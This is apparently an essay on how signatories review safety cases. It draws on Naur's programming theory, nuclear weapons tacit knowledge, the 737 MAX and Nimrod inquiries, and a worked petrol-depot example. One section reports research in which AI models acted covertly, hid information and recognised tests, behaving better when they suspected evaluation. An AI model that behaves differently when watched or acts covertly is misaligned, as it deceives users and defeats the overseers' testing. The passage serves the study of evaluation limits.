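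AI researchers recommend safety cases partly because other industries use them. Feakins and colleagues reply that this is no reason to trust the method if the AI version leaves out what those industries actually do. Someone could still value AI safety cases for making the reasoning explicit, but could not then cite the reputation of nuclear safety cases in their favor.

Feakins and colleagues offer an example of their own, with the top claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They consider the danger that the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the danger that it only appears to share its developers' aims. For each danger, they make separate arguments for development, deployment and the period after release. Their evidence comes from published research on various models and methods, so the example shows where a developer's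 evidence would go but does not make the case for any actual model. To complete it, a developer would have to explain what it removed from the training data, what it left in and why.

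## Knowledge that documents do not carry

Even if a developer completed every branch of that argument, a careful reader could read it all and still not understand the system. Adding pages may not help, because people cannot always write down what they know.

### What the builders of a compiler knew

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Peter Naur (1985) argued that programmers mainly produce their own understanding of how a program deals with some part of the world, and that documentation is secondary. He called this understanding a "theory", a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

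One of Naur's cases concerns a compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions for a machine. A team he calls group A had written a good one. Group B wanted to extend the programming language slightly and use it on a different computer. Group A gave them the annotated program, full documentation and extensive written discussion of the design, and agreed to review their plans. In several major cases, group B proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's simple structure, even though that structure already offered a way to do the job. Group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions.

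The documentation discussed those existing facilities at length, and Group B was highly motivated, but the group didn't see that the information applied to their problem. Naur argues that using a theory depends on noticing that a new situation resembles a familiar one, and that nobody can reduce this noticing to rules. People who understand Newton's mechanics, for example, can see that it covers both pendulums and planets. Naur compares seeing such similarities to recognising a face or the taste of a wine.

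Naur says that the builders' knowledge goes beyond the documents in three ways. They can explain how each part of the program relates to the world, why it is the way it is, and how best to change it. Even when they justify a choice by citing a design rule, someone first had to judge that the rule was relevant. He concludes that recovering the theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible".

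His evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. It consists of a few cases he saw himself or heard about from people involved. He offers no controlled experiment, although he criticises advocates of programming methods for the same omission. Group B always had group A's advice, so the case doesn't show how they would have managed without it. Other programmers did later take over group B's compiler without that help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

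Naur weakens the claim when he warns that trying to recover a theory will be costly and may produce one that differs from the original. This weaker claim is easier to believe and more worrying for a signatory. Someone who reads eight hundred pages about a plant will form some idea of how it works, but that idea may differ from the engineers', and neither the reader nor the engineers will necessarily notice.

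Barn and Clark reconsidered Naur's paper in the light of modern software engineering, and they agree that the field pays too much attention to methods, notations and models. They want new tools for a design process based on theory building. Better tools might well help engineers explain themselves, but group B ran into trouble even though they already had an explanation.

### The textbook that a bomb designer could not write

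MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the world could partly lose the ability to build nuclear weapons if their design depends on tacit knowledge and one generation of designers retires without training another. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle.

A version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers there used large computer programs to predict how a weapon would explode, but the programs left out some of the physics. They counted a prediction as pretty good if the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. Sometimes a program gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Designers therefore relied on judgement to decide which results to trust.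 One of them tried to set this knowledge down in a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". New designers learned mostly by working alongside senior colleagues. Those with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained.

MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that some of these people were fighting a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to call their judgement indispensable. The history of other countries' weapons also counts against the strongest version of the argument. Several states built a bomb without much personal contact with an earlier successful programme, and their first tests all seem to have worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that even the Soviet and British programmes, which set out to copy an American design, had to reinvent much of it. If so, skilled people can recreate tacit knowledge when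 they have time, money and the freedom to experiment, none of which is available to a signatory who has only a weekend to read the document.

### Does a decision need as much?

Two points limit how far Naur's argument applies to safety documents. First, a safety document has a more modest purpose than a set of plans, because nobody expects the signatory to rebuild the system. Someone who couldn't design a footbridge could still sensibly approve one after seeing it carry five times its expected load. Second, a safety case records reasons, which programs and engineering drawings mostly don't.

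But some decisions need the builders' judgement too. Nuclear weapons contain thousands of parts, and a few always get nicked or scratched in the factory. Scrapping or fully testing every damaged part would have cost too much, so the factories asked the designers whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at the Livermore laboratory handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system. They only had to approve or reject a part, much as a signatory approves or rejects a system, but the laboratory wanted people with years of experience to do it.

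How much judgement a decision needs depends partly on the design's margin for error. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that competition for smaller and lighter weapons had pushed some designs "near the cliff", where a slight change in conditions might make the weapon fail. Everyone involved agreed that those designs needed experienced judgement. The need was more debatable for larger, cruder weapons, because they can tolerate larger changes in conditions.

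At the petrol depot, likewise, the signatory can ignore the inlet valve's sluggishness in January if the valve closes when the tank is 70 per cent full. If it closes at 98 per cent, the safety argument depends partly on a maintenance fitter's feel for that valve, whether or not anyone has written it down. A signatory who cannot acquire that feel can still ask for a lower fill level, which would reduce the reliance on what only the fitter knows but would also mean storing less petrol.

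Naur's argument applies most fully to modifications, because group B had the documents and still found it hard to judge proposed changes. The signatory will need either some of the builders' understanding or continued access to the builders.

### A changed function on the 737 MAX

Most of what the safety documents for the Boeing 737 MAX left out was much easier to write down. The aircraft had a flight control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. According to an investigation by the majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, MCAS took its input from only one of the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air.

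On 29 October 2018, false readings from that sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed soon after leaving Jakarta. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. They reported their findings in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Boeing had originally designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns, but extended it to low speeds during the flight programme because the aircraft handled unacceptably as it approached a stall. In a covering letter, the review's chair said this changed MCAS from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one. Yet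 Boeing didn't update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the extension.

No single document gave the FAA a clear account of MCAS either. Boeing had produced many of the documents by revising those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was split among several. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment, while the detailed analysis, including important assumptions, stayed in Boeing's internal papers. Even the summary arrived too late to influence the design. Some people at the FAA knew about MCAS, but separate groups had each received only part of the information. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concludes that if the technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded a special analysis of this new use of the stabiliser. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator,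 the control surface pilots use to raise the nose.

The case that MCAS was safe also depended on the assumption that a pilot would take one second to recognise a false activation and three more to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move just over one degree in those four seconds, which a pilot should have been able to overcome.

The arithmetic is correct, but the four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and how to respond. The review found no studies to support the figure. Three of the four seconds dated from decades earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer delays, even when the pilots expected the event. The calculation also covers only one activation, whereas the Lion Air crew faced repeated activations while other alarms added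 to the confusion.

Another check used the wrong speed. To show that pilots could handle a badly positioned stabiliser, Boeing assumed three seconds of movement at 0.2 degrees per second, or 0.6 degrees in all. At the MCAS rate, the stabiliser would have moved 0.81 degrees. Anyone who knew both the speed of MCAS and the basis of this check could have objected.

The FAA board that assesses pilot training knew even less about MCAS, because information about it disappeared from the draft of the pilots' operating manual during certification. The board therefore couldn't properly judge what pilots needed to learn about the function.

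The day before the Lion Air crash, the same fault occurred on the same aircraft with a different crew. An off-duty pilot in the spare seat recognised what was happening and told them to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser or the switches, so the next crew took off without information that might have saved them.

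Documents were only partly to blame. The House committee's staff also blame a lack of transparency among Boeing's managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. A better template won't make a company disclose information it is keeping from its regulator. The Joint Authorities Technical Review is more cautious about motives, but it did find signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made certification decisions on the FAA's behalf.

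The case is also partly an argument for good documents, because most of the relevant knowledge existed and a single up-to-date account of MCAS might have brought it together. The review recommends that the FAA reject descriptions split among several documents, and that every change be assessed for its effect on the whole aircraft.

Such an account could not have given a realistic figure for how long ordinary pilots would take to respond to a false activation, because nobody had established one. The assumed four seconds looked like a measurement, so readers had little reason to suspect that the real figure was missing.

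### When nobody has the full explanation

Engineers can read the code of a conventional program and may be able to ask the programmers why each part is there. The developers of a trained AI model choose its general design, its data and the training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve its output. But nobody chose the individual numbers, and nobody can say what most of them contribute to a particular answer. A safety case could include everything the developers know, including their test results, and still lack a full explanation of how the model works.

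The bomb designers also worked with computer programs that sometimes gave the right answer for unknown reasons. They made up for it with judgement built up over years of tests. AI developers probably acquire a similar feel for their models. But while the physics of a bomb doesn't change from one design to the next, a developer's feel for one model may be a poor guide to its replacement a few months later.

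Interpretability researchers try to recover the missing explanation by studying the activity inside a model. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published partial maps of the steps one of its models took to reach particular answers. Anthropic said that even for short, simple prompts its method captured only a fraction of the computation, and that people needed hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. By 2026, developers were also using interpretability to investigate specific worries about a model before releasing it. Such work can give a signatory useful evidence about those worries, but it is still far from a complete account of a large model.

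Without such an account, developers depend heavily on tests, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by hiding information from users. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions in the tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models getting better at spotting tests.

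Suppose a model acts covertly in 0.4 per cent of tests, but never when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises half of the tests, it acts covertly in 0.8 per cent of the rest. If it recognises 95 per cent of them, it acts covertly in 8 per cent of the rest. The test report would give the same 0.4 per cent in both cases, although in the second case the model might act covertly ten times as often in ordinary use.

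Later work has not removed the problem. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model that same September, Anthropic wrote that when it suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of them. According to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research saw so much awareness of testing in its preliminary work that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment (whether its aims match its developers' intentions) without substantial further experiments.

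If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that it will behave well in use. It may still do so, so none of this proves that the models are dangerous. The switch at the petrol depot, by contrast, works the same way on the day of its monthly test as on any other day. Running another thousand recognisable tests on a model would produce a more precise figure, but would not show whether the model behaves the same way in use. Developers could make the tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use, monitor the model in service, or limit what it can do.

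### Making the document and reading it

A defender of safety cases could accept most of this and reply that people get the main benefit from producing the document together. Google's developers, for instance, found the flaws in their road closure system while someone was questioning them, and the master's student at the manufacturing plant learned about the process by interviewing its experts.

Naur's view of training supports this reply. He thought newcomers could acquire a theory only by working closely with people who already had it, as music students learn by playing under supervision. Group B learned most when it proposed a design and group A showed what was wrong with it. The nuclear laboratories trained their designers in much the same way, with senior staff reviewing the younger designers' simulations.

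These are all anecdotes, and none compares people who made a document with people who studied it equally hard. But the reply is plausible, because making a document forces people to answer questions that a reader can skip.

If the benefit of a safety analysis comes from making it, a signatory who only reads it misses most of that benefit. The FAA was in an even weaker position when the 737 MAX was certified. It at first retained approval of the MCAS system safety documents, then delegated it to Boeing. About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing organisation that certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review says these engineers may have lacked the technical insight to assess compliance because they had not been involved enough. It also believes that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would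 probably have led to a safer design.

However, a signatory who spends two years with the design team may pick up its blind spots along with its knowledge, and will find it harder to reject the work of friends. The review itself recommends that manufacturers have a safety function independent of the design organisation. Group B's experience suggests a compromise in which the signatory could propose changes to the system, predict what each would do, and have the engineers correct the predictions. The signatory would learn from the engineers without designing anything they would later have to judge.

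The people who made the document also leave. Naur calls a program dead once the team that held its theory has broken up, even if it still runs and produces useful results. The loss becomes visible only when someone wants a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A plant can likewise run for decades after the people who wrote its safety case have retired. A signatory could make approval conditional on some of those people staying available and training successors, and could review the approval if they leave.

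Working on the safety case together helps less when the system is a trained model. The signatory can learn where the knowledge of the training team, the testers and the security staff ends, but the joint work cannot supply the explanation they lack.

Reading may still be enough for some decisions. If a depot fills its tank to 70 per cent, rarely changes its equipment and has someone on site with the authority to stop a delivery, the signatory can probably rely on a clear document. The signatory should talk to the fitter if the depot wants to fill the tank to 98 per cent.

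## Reviewing a safety case before signing it

Reviewing a safety case, even a clear one, requires questioning individual risks as well as reading carefully from start to finish. The Nimrod's manufacturers spent four years on its safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds for it. According to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, it was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody had properly dealt with 40 per cent of the risks. One of these was that fuel could leak onto hot pipes in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression, which later killed all 14 people on board. A reviewer who had picked out that risk and asked how the crew would put out a fire would have found no answer.

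A signatory can't check everything, so the review has to focus on the parts where a mistake would matter most. Suppose the petrol depot wants to fill its 100,000-litre tank to 98 per cent instead of 70. The engineers have written a new safety case, and the director has to decide whether to sign it.

### Read the top claim and its limits

The top claim is that the tank will not overflow during deliveries by road tanker while the gauge and the switch are both in service. The director should start by writing down what this claim leaves out. It doesn't cover deliveries made while the switch is away for repair, or petrol leaking from a hose, which can also burn.

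This takes ten minutes and often shows that the claim is narrower than the decision. An approval letter that is broader than the claim is an early sign of a poor review. For example, if the letter says "the tank may operate at 98 per cent", the director has also approved operating at that level on repair days, which nobody has argued is safe.

The wording of the claim also matters. Haddon-Cave agrees with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety researchers at the University of York, that a safety case should argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe, and should identify where more work is needed. A director who reads "the risks are controlled" is more likely to ask how than one who reads "the tank is safe."

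### List what the teams assume about each other

Next, the reviewer copies out every assumption in the case that one team makes about another team's work. At the depot, the engineers who chose the 98 per cent limit assumed the valve closes in 45 seconds and tankers pump 1,000 litres a minute. But the fitter knows the valve takes 90 seconds in January, and the delivery company is about to buy pumps that are twice as fast.

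When the tank is 98 per cent full, it has room for another 2,000 litres. The table shows the most petrol that could enter while the valve is closing.

| | Pumps at 1,000 litres a minute | Pumps at 2,000 litres a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Valve closes in 45 seconds | 750 litres | 1,500 litres |
| Valve closes in 90 seconds | 1,500 litres | 3,000 litres |

A spill can happen only when the slow valve is combined with the new pumps. The slow valve is harmless with the old pumps, and the new pumps are harmless in summer. Neither the fitter nor the delivery company has any reason to mention the combination.

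The UK Ministry of Defence's procedure recommends listing such assumptions separately and having people with direct knowledge of the subject agree them early, well before anyone reviews the safety case report. This is good advice because by the time the report arrives, the project has usually spent so much money that people don't want to hear that an assumption about the pumps is wrong. In a poor review, each team has approved only its own entries in the list. The director should check that the fitter's name appears beside the assumption about the valve.

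### Follow a few branches down to the raw evidence

The director then picks three or four claims and traces each one down to its evidence. The best candidates are claims that would lead directly to a fire if they were false, with no second safeguard to prevent it. Steps in the argument that go well beyond their evidence also deserve attention. The ministry's procedure ranks arguments by how far they do this, with conclusions already contained in the evidence first, those that extrapolate from it second, and those based on expert opinion or custom last.

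One branch of the depot's safety case ends with the claim that the monthly test finds a dead switch. The evidence is a summary showing that the switch passed all 36 tests in three years. The director asks for the original test sheets and sees that the fitter has written "cleaned and tested" on every one. The results therefore show that the switch works when freshly cleaned, but very little about whether it works after gathering dirt for a month, which is the condition in which the depot relies on it.

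A weaker review would have confirmed only that the summary existed, carried the right signature and matched the reference in the safety case. Haddon-Cave cites a railway inspector who told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. They probably did so because a missing signature is much easier to spot than a bad test.

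Complicated calculations can discourage people from looking any further. Nancy Leveson of MIT, who developed STPA, describes such a case in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Leveson, 2014), an email discussion among safety engineers. A European regulator admitted that his staff could not understand the details of the systems they certified, so they accepted calculations of the probability of an accident instead. When she asked how they could tell whether the calculations were even reasonable, he had no answer.

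### Question the authors and the operators

Documents rarely mention what people do when a procedure is inconvenient. The depot's case assumes that drivers never bypass the valve. The director could ask a driver what happens when the valve shuts with 500 litres still in the tanker. The driver might say that everyone opens the bypass for a minute to avoid taking the petrol back. With the tank at 70 per cent, this has never caused a spill, so nobody has had a reason to stop doing it or to report it.

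None of the people who flew or maintained the Nimrod helped to write its safety case, and very few knew that it existed. At the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, senior railway executives said they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were. A director who interviews only the people who wrote the safety case will probably understand the document well but have a poor picture of how work is done at the depot.

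The authors are still worth questioning, preferably one at a time, about which claim they would check if they had another month and which part they argued about. The director should also ask what advice they rejected, which can be more useful to know than what they accepted. Under the ministry's procedure, a project that does not follow independent specialist advice has to justify the decision with evidence, and must refer the matter upwards if it keeps discounting a safety concern that specialists keep raising.

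### Does arguing for safety make people see only safety?

Leveson doubts an assumption behind all of this, that people will recognise evidence that a system is unsafe when they find it. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports them and overlook the rest, which is known as confirmation bias. She says that this bias leads to incorrect safety cases and that it affects reviewers as well as the people who write them.

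Many people who work with safety cases take the objection about confirmation bias seriously. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* notes that Leveson's criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases for resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they find the objection about confirmation bias credible.

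Leveson prefers regulators to require specific procedures because, she argues, a company that has to follow a fixed process can't choose which information to present. A rule to test the depot's switch before cleaning it would have helped. But rules can also be wrong. On the 737 MAX, Boeing allowed pilots four seconds to respond, an unrealistic figure that came from official guidance.

Other engineers have questioned whether the bias is as damaging as she says. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why it doesn't badly affect the engineers who assess designs in civil aviation, which has an excellent safety record without safety cases. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a thread on the same mailing list, knew of companies that presented the same argument for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias among the assessors. These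 are the impressions of experienced people, but bias is hard for the people involved to notice. The aviation example also looks weaker since the 737 MAX crashes, although investigators worried more about pressure on assessors than about their reasoning.

Both sides may be right about different parts of the work. Anyone who assembles a case has to choose what to include, and the bias can do great damage at that stage. A signatory who receives only the selected evidence can hardly correct for the bias by trying to be open-minded, so they need someone to look for evidence against the case.

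### Look for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. "I'm not comfortable with the switch" is not a defeater, because nobody can investigate it. These are:

- The maintenance log shows that the switch failed to close the valve last March. This contradicts the claim.
- The fitter cleans the switch before every test. This weakens the evidence.
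- A switch can pass its test today and corrode within two weeks. This attacks the step from the evidence to the claim, even if the test itself was perfect.

Each defeater suggests something to do. The fitter can explain what happened in March, test the switch before cleaning it, and test it every week for a while. If the log refers to a different tank, the first defeater no longer applies, but the safety case should still mention it so that the next reviewer doesn't spend a day finding the same entry.

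The most developed version of this practice is Assurance 2.0, a method created by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. It makes the search for defeaters part of writing the case. Authors record their doubts alongside the argument, investigate them and note how they resolved each one. Any that remain become residual doubts, which someone has to judge acceptable. This addresses a limitation that BlackBerry QNX, which makes safety-critical software, sees in Goal Structuring Notation. Authors can mark a claim as doubtful in the diagram, but the notation has no way to work out how that doubt affects the claims above it.

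Assurance 2.0 also assesses evidence by how well it separates a true claim from a false one. Suppose the director is 90 per cent sure that the switch is sound. A sound switch passes the test 99 times in 100, but a corroded one passes 90 times in 100 because the fitter cleans it first. Another pass should raise the director's confidence only to about 91 per cent. If the fitter stopped cleaning the switch and a corroded one passed only 10 times in 100, one pass would raise that confidence to about 99 per cent. Thirty-six passes on a cleaned switch are therefore weaker evidence than they may seem, because a corroded switch would usually pass the same test.

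The people who wrote a safety case may still go easy on their own argument, so someone else should try to refute it. The UK Ministry of Defence expects people to keep trying to refute the case throughout the life of the system, and to question the whole case if they find evidence that undermines an argument they had accepted. An independent reviewer can do this without having to defend two years of work. Leveson replies that good reviewers are scarce. In 2014, Norway had about 100 people checking 105 offshore oil installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. With about 58 installations each, even independent American inspectors would have little time to look for defeaters.

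### Familiar ways for an argument to go wrong

Bad safety cases tend to have similar faults, so reviewers don't have to think of every doubt themselves. Kelly's 2008 article "Are Safety Cases Working?", which Haddon-Cave summarises, describes seven traps. The examples from the depot are invented.

| Trap | How it might look at the depot |
|---|---|
| The apologetic case | "The valve is slow in winter, but that's fine because we have few deliveries then" |
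| Treating the document as the goal | Nobody can name anything at the depot that changed because of the analysis |
| Approximating the truth | The diagram says that all hazards are controlled, but the hazard log lists four as open |
| The routine case | Forty pages list standards the tank meets, and none explains why it can't overflow |
| Shelf-ware | The night operator has never seen the safety case |
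| An imbalance of skills | Three people wrote the case and nobody had the job of challenging it |
| The illusion of pictures | A wall chart has 300 coloured boxes, and visitors admire it |

Kelly calls the second trap the biggest. It is also the hardest for a signatory to notice, since a signatory mostly sees documents.

Fallacies are faults in reasoning. In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues published a taxonomy of those they had found in real safety cases, including circular reasoning, missing evidence and ambiguous language. In the depot's safety case, it would be circular to argue that the gauge is reliable because the depot buys only reliable gauges. A more tempting mistake would be to argue that the new limit is safe because the tank hasn't overflowed in ten years. Throughout that time the depot stopped filling at 70 per cent, which left 30,000 litres of spare room to absorb any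 overfilling when drivers opened the bypass.

A fallacy in an argument doesn't show that the conclusion is false. The tank might be safe at 98 per cent, so the director should ask for a better argument before assuming that it isn't.

### What the numbers can tell a signatory

Suppose that, after checking, the director is 95 per cent sure of each of four claims: the valve closes in time, nothing can disable the gauge and the switch together, the monthly test finds a dead switch, and drivers leave the bypass shut. The argument needs all four to be true.

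If the claims are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true does not change the director's confidence in the others, the director can multiply their probabilities. Four claims at 95 per cent give 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81 per cent. If they are not independent, the answer is between 80 and 95 per cent. It is 80 per cent if the doubts never overlap, because the four 5 per cent doubts add up to 20, and 95 per cent if they overlap completely, perhaps because all four claims depend on the word of the same fitter.

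Overall confidence is much lower in a longer argument. If the director is 95 per cent confident in each of twenty independent claims, confidence in the whole argument is about 36 per cent. If the claims may not be independent, it could be anywhere from zero to 95 per cent, because twenty doubts of 5 per cent can add up to 100. To guarantee 95 per cent overall, however the doubts are related, the director would need 99.75 per cent confidence in each claim. Few people can tell whether they are 95 or 99.75 per cent sure that drivers behave as they should.

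The 81 per cent is not the chance that the tank is safe, either. The tank can stay safe even when a claim is false, because a driver might open the bypass without spilling anything. Petrol could also escape in a way the argument doesn't cover, even if all four claims are true.

Test results need similar care. If a supplier reports that a new switch worked in all 3,000 trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, as with the 3,000 replayed quota cuts. That is the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, because a switch that failed more often would have less than about a 5 per cent chance of passing every trial. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

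This holds only if the trials represent ordinary use and the supplier reports all of them. Suppose the supplier tried 20 designs, each of which fails once in a thousand uses. The chance that at least one gets through 3,000 trials without a failure is about 64 per cent. If the depot sees only that design's results, it will think the switch is better than it is. The director should therefore ask how many designs the supplier tested. The director could also ask to see the minor faults, such as loose wires, because if there are none in 3,000 trials, it may be that nobody was recording them.

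Researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to combine such judgements into a single confidence figure. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and, for nine, found examples that produced implausible answers. For two of the other three, the original papers had no worked example to build on.

In one example with 21 hazards, the method gives a figure of 0.80 for how well the evidence supports the claim that all are under control. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence about one hazard almost worthless. The figure fell only to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighed the bad. When they described 19 of the hazards as a single larger one, the figure dropped to 0.08, although the system and the evidence were the same. A team could therefore raise its figure by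 splitting its hazards into smaller ones.

In another method, lowering the confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent reduced confidence that the system was safe from 90 per cent to 86 per cent. A third method judges a hazard log by whether someone independent checked it and whether there are records of who took part and how competent they were. The log could score very highly even if those records showed that two incompetent engineers had done the work.

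Graydon and Holloway object to using these methods to approve dangerous systems when nobody has shown that the results can be trusted, though they don't blame probability theory itself. They warn that exact figures may look more trustworthy than an honest verbal judgement. Their criticism also applies to the director's 81 per cent, which comes from multiplying four guesses. The calculation is still a useful warning that four fairly good claims make a weaker argument than they appear to, but it would be a poor reason to sign.

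*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a 2025 paper by Stephen Barrett and others, applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. They found it hard to quantify their confidence, but thought that trying could improve the safety case. They also proposed having a panel of language models make the estimates so that the results would be easier to reproduce. Graydon and Holloway had already pointed out that reproducibility is not enough, since a method that always answers "medium" is perfectly reproducible.

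### How consistently people judge an argument

Little research has examined how well people judge safety arguments. In one experiment, described by Graydon and Holloway, Cyra and Górski had 31 master's students rate steps in an argument on a five-point scale. When the same student rated the same step twice, the two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point, depending on the kind of step. A reviewer might therefore have "high" confidence in the depot's switch on Monday and "medium" confidence on Friday without having learned anything new. Professionals may be more consistent than the students were, and the experiment did not test whether the ratings were correct.

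Another team showed its confidence method to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would lead to more accurate assessments. Thirteen thought it would, and eight had no view. The team did not test whether the experts' assessments became more accurate.

In his reply to Leveson, Andrew Rae of the University of York listed some of the missing experiments. He wanted to know which errors reviewers are good at finding, whether an explicit argument helps them find weaknesses, and how much it affects them to hear beforehand that a system is probably safe. He suggested that people who disagree about safety cases design the experiments together.

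An organisation could test its own reviewers without waiting for that research. It could plant ten errors in a copy of an old safety case and ask them to review it. If they find only four, they have probably been missing real errors too.

### Record what stays open

Some of the doubts on the director's list will remain unresolved after the review. Each of these needs an owner, a way to resolve it and a restriction that applies until then.

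| Open doubt | Who will settle it, and how | Until then |
|---|---|---|
| The switch may corrode between monthly tests | The fitter will test it weekly for three months without cleaning it first | Test before every delivery |
| Drivers may open the bypass | The depot manager will fit a lock and keep the key | A supervisor watches each delivery |
| Fast pumps may overfill the tank in January | The delivery company and the fitter will time a real delivery | Fill to 90 per cent |

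Filling to 90 per cent leaves room for 10,000 litres, enough for the slow valve and the fast pumps together. The depot gets most of the extra storage now and can ask for the rest when it has the evidence.

A restriction works only if people know about it. The UK Ministry of Defence's procedure calls for a project to consider how it will tell the people affected and enforce the restriction, and it warns against rushing these decisions to meet a milestone. At the depot, the supervisor and the drivers need to know about the 90 per cent limit, and the gauge needs a new setting.

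An empty list of open doubts, or one with every entry marked "ongoing", should worry a signatory more than a long list. The director cannot pass the open doubts on to the independent reviewer, because under the ministry's procedure, following a specialist's advice does not transfer responsibility to the specialist.

### Explain the case back to its authors

Finally, the director closes the document and explains the argument to the people who wrote it, with the fitter and a driver in the room. Doctors and nurses use the same check, called teach-back, when they ask patients to describe in their own words how they will take a medicine. The director's explanation takes about an hour and tests most of the abilities that Hills associates with understanding.

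The director might begin, "If the gauge misses a full tank, the switch shuts the valve before petrol reaches the rim." The fitter asks what happens if the power fails. The director says that the gauge and switch have separate supplies, so one of them will still work. The fitter then asks about the valve, which has a motor and stays open without power. The director may have missed this in the document, or the document may have left it out, but either way they have found the problem before the safety case is signed.

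The safety case's authors should also describe a change, such as a larger tanker, a new driver or a very cold week, and ask the signer to predict its effects. It helps if the authors write down their own predictions first. Otherwise they may be too polite to correct the person who pays them, and they won't discover whether they disagree with each other.

If the director reads from the slides while the authors nod, the exercise has failed. If the director tries and gets several answers wrong, the remedy is usually to talk to the fitter again or improve a page in the document, then make a second attempt, and the director can put off signing until then.

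## What a signature has meant in law and in accident inquiries

A director who signs the depot's safety case without being able to explain it will probably face no consequences, because most tanks never overflow. Courts and inquiries tend to ask what a signer understood only after people have died. They examined this in unusual detail after a Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan and after two walkways fell into a hotel lobby in Kansas City.

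### How the Nimrod's fire risk became "tolerable"

Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, had been in service since 1969 when it was lost on 2 September 2006. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew received a fire warning from the bomb bay eleven minutes after taking on fuel from a tanker aircraft. They turned towards Kandahar and declared an emergency. Their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning, and soon afterwards a Harrier pilot reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

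Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames design flaws from three different decades. Hawker Siddeley fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added a cooling pack with its own duct in about 1979, and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on the hot ducts. An earlier warning, the rupture of one of these ducts on another Nimrod in November 2004, did not prevent the accident.

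In November 2004 the Nimrod's safety case was still unfinished. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

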